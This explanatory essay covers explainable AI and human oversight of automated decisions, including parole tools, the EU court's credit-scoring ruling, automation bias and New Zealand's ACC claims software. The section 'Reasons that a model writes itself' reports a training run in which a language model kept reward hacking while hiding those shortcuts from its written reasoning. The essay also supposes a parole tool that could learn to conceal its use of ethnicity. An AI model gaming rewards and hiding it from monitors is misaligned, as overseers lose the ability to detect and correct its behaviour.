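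An explanation can also predict a tool's scores accurately without identifying their cause. Zerilli considers a tool that uses age and criminal history but not race, in a population where all three are correlated. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. But for a prisoner who alleges discrimination, it matters whether the tool used race or something correlated with it. A stricter test would change each input while keeping the others fixed, and check whether the score changes. Zerilli describes methods that do this, but his conditions do not require them. The explanation for Peters's imagined network, which cited age when the network relied on ethnicity, could meet Zerilli's conditions but fail the stricter test.

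The revision deals better with Günther and Kasirzadeh. Zerilli concedes the point about the aircraft by accepting that engineers need design-level explanations to repair malfunctions and improve performance. He also accepts explanations that mention no beliefs, provided they are brief and predictive. His argument therefore no longer depends on saying what the dog network believes, but it loses much of what Dennett's theory contributed to the original. An explanation that is both brief and predictive may still not exist. If many features matter equally, as Zerilli admits, a short list will not predict the result and a complete one will be too long to understand.

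Zerilli adds a case in which people know the system's reason but cannot judge it. A model may predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. They probably recover more often because hospitals treat them more aggressively, and a doctor who did not know this might wrongly send them home. He says such cases call for a deeper explanation, but a description of the software would not supply the missing information, which is about hospitals.

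Some philosophers doubt that explanation is the main issue. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. If they are right, even an accurate explanation may come too late, because it cannot give a prisoner the consideration the board failed to give before deciding.

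### What European law now requires

The Otago authors discussed two parts of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by automated means, with exceptions such as when the person consents. Organisations that rely on consent must provide safeguards, and Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, lists among these a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 15(1)(h) separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

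Neither provision made clear how detailed the explanation had to be. The authors worried that regulators might ask for too much. They cited draft guidance from a European advisory body, which said that organisations should supply a complex mathematical explanation if experts needed one to verify the process.

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on what meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her such information, as SCL reports in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to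 explanations* (2025).

The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is a sensitivity explanation. If a company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must turn to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

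The court therefore agrees with the Otago researchers about the form of an explanation. It is stricter than Zerilli about whether the explanation must be true, since a company that must describe what it actually did cannot rely on an explanation that predicts well but names the wrong factor. The customer could hardly detect such an error from the explanation alone, but an authority or court with access to the confidential material would have a better chance.

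### Reasons that a model writes itself

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can now write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This reasoning resembles the explanation of why Mary stayed at home, and no second program has to produce it. But it helps a reviewer only if it reflects what the model does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence that training can weaken this connection. The evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of scoring well in training without doing the task as intended.

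Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a model trained with a penalty on its written reasoning. During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

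Zerilli's 2022 paper had assumed that machine-learning systems explain themselves in good faith because they are too simple to have deceptive motives. The training run does not show that the model had such motives. A penalty can teach a model to leave out certain words without giving it a wish to deceive, but the reasoning becomes less reliable either way. The run was small, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

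Companies that build tools for parole or lending could unintentionally train a model to hide its reasons. If they trained it until reviewers stopped objecting to the reasons it gave, it might stop mentioning a prisoner's ethnicity but continue to use it. Reviewers can test for this without trusting the model's explanation by changing only the ethnicity in the file and comparing the two results.

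## Why human supervisors miss machine errors, and what the authors recommend

A good explanation won't expose a mistake in a parole score if the official responsible for checking the score has stopped reading the file. The second Otago paper is about this control problem. According to Zerilli and colleagues, other researchers had arguably identified it by 1980, but its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on people who run automated industrial processes. The main irony she describes is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more important its human operator may be.

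The authors divide the problem into four difficulties, three of them from Bainbridge. One is capacity. If an organisation installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the person supervising it has no sound basis for deciding which outputs to accept. Some systems are also too fast to follow. While a trader diagnoses a fault in a high-frequency trading program, the program may make many more trades. Another difficulty is attention. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. A further difficulty, which Bainbridge barely mentioned, is attitude. Later research found that operators come to assume that a system which usually works always will.

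The fourth is skill, which fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may be a novice when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, provides some medical evidence for this. They compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths when working without AI, before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The rate fell from 28.4% of patients to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop.

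The authors focus on supervisors' attitudes and distinguish two failures. Automation complacency means that people stop monitoring a system because they assume it works. Automation bias means that they trust its output over other evidence, including their own senses. For example, a complacent parole board member never opens a prisoner's file, while one with automation bias reads in the file that the prisoner is seriously ill and unlikely to reoffend, but follows the high risk score anyway.

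The authors think a complacent attitude comes before inattention, since people let themselves be distracted only from a system they trust. They cite research in which operators became more vigilant when the automation was less reliable. Complacency can look like a simple lack of attention because it gets worse when people have other work to do.

### Why a better tool can let more errors through

The number of errors that get past a supervisor depends on how many the tool makes and what share of them the supervisor catches. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 decisions.

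| Tool's error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| 2% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 0% | 20 |

The first tool makes 2.5 times as many errors as the second, but the supervisor misses 10% of the first tool's errors and 40% of the second's, so the second tool does more damage even though it is more accurate. The third tool is so accurate that it is the safest of the three even without supervision.

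The authors say that decades of research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control support this pattern. Their evidence from official decisions is much thinner. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match a model's. They also mention a risk tool in Washington, D.C., which officials used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, apparently because everyone assumed that someone had validated it. Both cases suggest misplaced trust, but neither shows that trust grew as the tool improved. A parole board, which decides one case at a time, also differs from an operator watching a dial because each new file gives it a fresh reason to look. The authors acknowledge that the control problem had received little serious study in machine learning. Their claim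 about parole boards is a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody had tested it.

### The three options

Zerilli and colleagues do not think anyone can cure the tendency itself. They offer three ways of working around it in high-stakes decisions:

1. Use a plainly imperfect tool as an aid, since people stay alert to a system they don't trust.
2. Divide the task, automating some parts and leaving a person fully in charge of the others.
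3. Wait until the tool is much better than people before using it.

The authors prefer to give the person and the machine separate tasks. At a border, for example, electronic gates can check passports while officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs. The person has absorbing work to do and can ignore the automated part. In some tasks, the person and the machine can also hand control back and forth, as a driver does with cruise control, which keeps the driver's skills in use. The authors think switching control like this is safe only when the two are about equally good at the task.

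Dividing the task does not remove the problem if the officer must still monitor the automated part, and the officer's other duties could make complacency worse. The authors therefore require each automated part to meet the same high standard as a tool that takes over the whole decision, so the second option usually depends on the third. The advantage of dividing the task is that software is more likely to meet the standard on a small task than on a large one.

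The authors defend the first option by arguing that even a tool bad enough to keep people alert may be worth having, because it can contribute something people lack. A program that predicts reoffending can find patterns in the records of thousands of prisoners, and it doesn't get tired towards the end of a day of hearings. But they urge great caution, since the control problem may return unnoticed as such tools improve.

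This option also assumes that people recognise a poor tool when they use one. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by behavioural researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. Participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked. A judge may see a risk score as objective even if it is often wrong.

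### Training, warnings and planted errors

The paper gives reasons to doubt most of the usual remedies, not only training. Briefing people explicitly about automation bias does not reduce it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires that judges who use COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, receive written warnings about it, and this finding suggests the warnings may not help. Adding a second supervisor may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

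Accountability looks more promising. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. According to a later review, the result was not conclusive, and the authors note that the study concerned automation bias, not complacency.

They also see promise in "catch trials", in which managers plant errors to keep supervisors alert. They class this as a hidden version of the first option, since it works by making a good system less reliable. In a parole office, someone would have to make sure that no planted error affected a real prisoner.

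### New Zealand's accident claims

The authors' example of good design is the claims system of New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs a compulsory no-fault scheme for injuries. When they wrote, ACC received about 2 million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. Its new software puts each claim through three checkpoints. The first checks that the form is complete and the claimant eligible. The second searches the description for words that match a known type of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury. The third uses a statistical model based on 12 million past claims to estimate the probability that ACC should accept the claim. If the probability is high enough, the software accepts the claim. If not, another model rates the claim's complexity, and the software accepts the claim if it is simple. Staff handle any claim that fails a checkpoint.

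The software can accept a claim or pass it on to a person, but it cannot decline one. The authors admire this because it turns a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. The software immediately accepts a claim for a cut that needs stitches, while a person considers the claim of someone with multiple severe injuries after a car crash.

The system seems to have worked well. An internal review from October 2019, released under the Official Information Act (ACC, 2022), found that it had automatically taken 1.18 million claims from lodgement to acceptance in its first year. ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour, compared with less than 20% before. The software at first accepted 70% of the claims it assessed, which exclude specialist types such as hearing loss. This left staff with too much work, so ACC lowered the thresholds until the rate reached 90%. Rates were similar for men and women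 and across ethnic groups. According to ACC (2025), it was accepting about 97% of all claims by January 2025, and the model still could not decline any.

By the time of the review, staff had checked about 37,000 of the automatic acceptances and found seven, or 0.02%, that ACC should have declined. This is impressively low, especially if they were checking the most doubtful cases. Under ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check*, a staff procedure last edited in 2023, they receive claims that scored just above the threshold. But the control problem applies to these staff too. They checked about 650 claims a week and found a wrong acceptance roughly once every two months, and the Otago authors expect people who almost never see an error to miss it. The true rate may therefore be higher, although a missed error here costs ACC money and doesn't harm the claimant.

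The software that classified accidents had more problems. It reduced "bit" to "bite", so it sometimes recorded people hit by a "bit of" something as injured by an animal. Such errors distorted the statistics that ACC used to evaluate its injury-prevention programmes, but would have given claimants no reason to complain. ACC's analysts had to modify 31 of the 229 classification models.

ACC has since adopted a tool with a very different purpose. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes HICO, which uses the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find people with minor injuries whose weekly payments ACC might suspend. HICO reads their medical notes and transcripts of their conversations with case managers. ACC began a trial in October 2025 and rolled the tool out in June 2026. ACC says people make all the decisions.

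In the trial, the tool's first version flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and staff found many false positives. ACC settled on a third version, which flagged about half. Clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of the claims reviewed with the tool, up from about 15% when staff had chosen the claims. The comparison cannot show whether this is because the tool is better at finding people who are no longer eligible or because its flag influences reviewers. Staff also had to ask the adviser a leading question, "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". ACC listed over-reliance on the tool among its risks.

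An ACC executive later said that reviewers had made no change to half of the about 2,100 claims the tool had flagged, so they are evidently not approving every flag (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*). The executive couldn't say how many of the other claims ended in suspension and how many in extra support. The tool has flagged too few claims to account for much of the overall rise in ACC's suspension letters, from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 between January and October 2026.

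The earlier claims software was safe because a person looked at any good claim it failed to recognise. HICO lacks this safeguard. If it wrongly flags someone who is still injured, the reviewer is their main protection against losing their payments. The first version's high error rate probably kept reviewers alert, and the authors' theory predicts that they will check less carefully as the tool improves.

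### Whether "better than human" is good enough

The authors say a tool must have "near perfect (better-than-human) reliability", which treats two different standards as one. In one of their own examples, a program predicted the rulings of the US Supreme Court correctly 75% of the time, while a group of 83 legal experts managed 60%. The authors say such software is approaching the standard, and even list it among systems that pose no control problem, although it is wrong in one case out of four.

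An agency that must choose between a tool and an unaided person should choose the tool if it is better than people. If the tool is nearly perfect, the agency can also drop supervision, because there is almost nothing left to catch. A tool that is right 75% of the time meets only the first of these standards, and a supervisor who noticed even a few of its mistakes could do a lot of good.

In the invented example above, the 5% tool with an alert supervisor let 50 errors through, so an unwatched tool would need an error rate of 0.5% or less to match it. If people working alone make mistakes in 3% of cases, a tool with a 2% error rate is better than they are, but it would still let 200 errors through if nobody watched it. An agency should therefore test the person, the tool and the two together on the same cases. The authors come close to this when they say that the choice between a sophisticated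 tool and a simpler one depends on the case, and that the sophisticated one should make "considerably fewer errors" than a proficient expert. But that threshold compares the tool only with the expert, not with the two working together.

### When supervisors do overrule the machine

The largest relevant experiment since the paper found a different kind of failure. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how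 well an applicant they chose had done.

One group decided without a program's advice. A second group had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either program very often, and they followed the two equally often. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still influenced their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair program showed no gender bias, and those with the generic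 program discriminated against women.

This doesn't refute the Otago paper, because people are unlikely to become complacent over 12 choices with an unfamiliar program, particularly when they aren't told which choices were right. It shows that oversight can fail when people overrule the machine freely, because they may overrule correct recommendations. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. Oversight sometimes works, however. The Parliament Magazine article mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

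### Answerability and the law

Human involvement matters for reasons besides catching errors. Slides for a conference of New Zealand's in-house lawyers, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), connect complacency with two faults in public law. An official who follows a tool blindly may have improperly delegated the decision and also "fettered" a discretion that the law requires them to exercise, even if the tool's advice was right. A parliament can remove some of the legal difficulty, as Australia's did when it allowed a minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain migration decisions, but making a decision lawful doesn't give the applicant someone who will listen. *Better together*, a legal article on oversight in the EU, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness for which human involvement matters.

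The better-than-human threshold does not address these purposes. Even if a parole tool were nearly perfect, a prisoner would still want someone to answer for the decision. A complacent supervisor can't properly do that, because someone who has not considered the case can't defend the decision, even if they signed it. The control problem therefore makes supervisors less able to answer for decisions as well as less able to catch errors.

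No published critique appears to address the second Otago paper directly. Goodger, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, recommends it to members of Knowledge Hub, a website for public servants, under the heading of good practice. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reached a similar view of human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), but proposed a different remedy. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and avoid blame for them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. These requirements address a gap in the Otago threshold, which would allow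 a very accurate tool even where the public objected to automating the decision.

European law still relies heavily on human supervisors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.

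Awareness is a weak requirement if the Otago authors are right that briefings don't reduce the bias. It may also be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that people disagree about which hiring decisions are fair. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to prove that bias led an overseer to a wrong one. According to the commentary, expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now.

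*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, recommends that organisations at least write down what can go wrong. Its example is software that scores recorded job interviews, which might understate how suitable an applicant is. The Parliament Magazine article goes further, arguing that the law should require tests of whether oversight works. An employer could run such a test with catch trials, planting 50 understated scores and counting how many its recruiters find.
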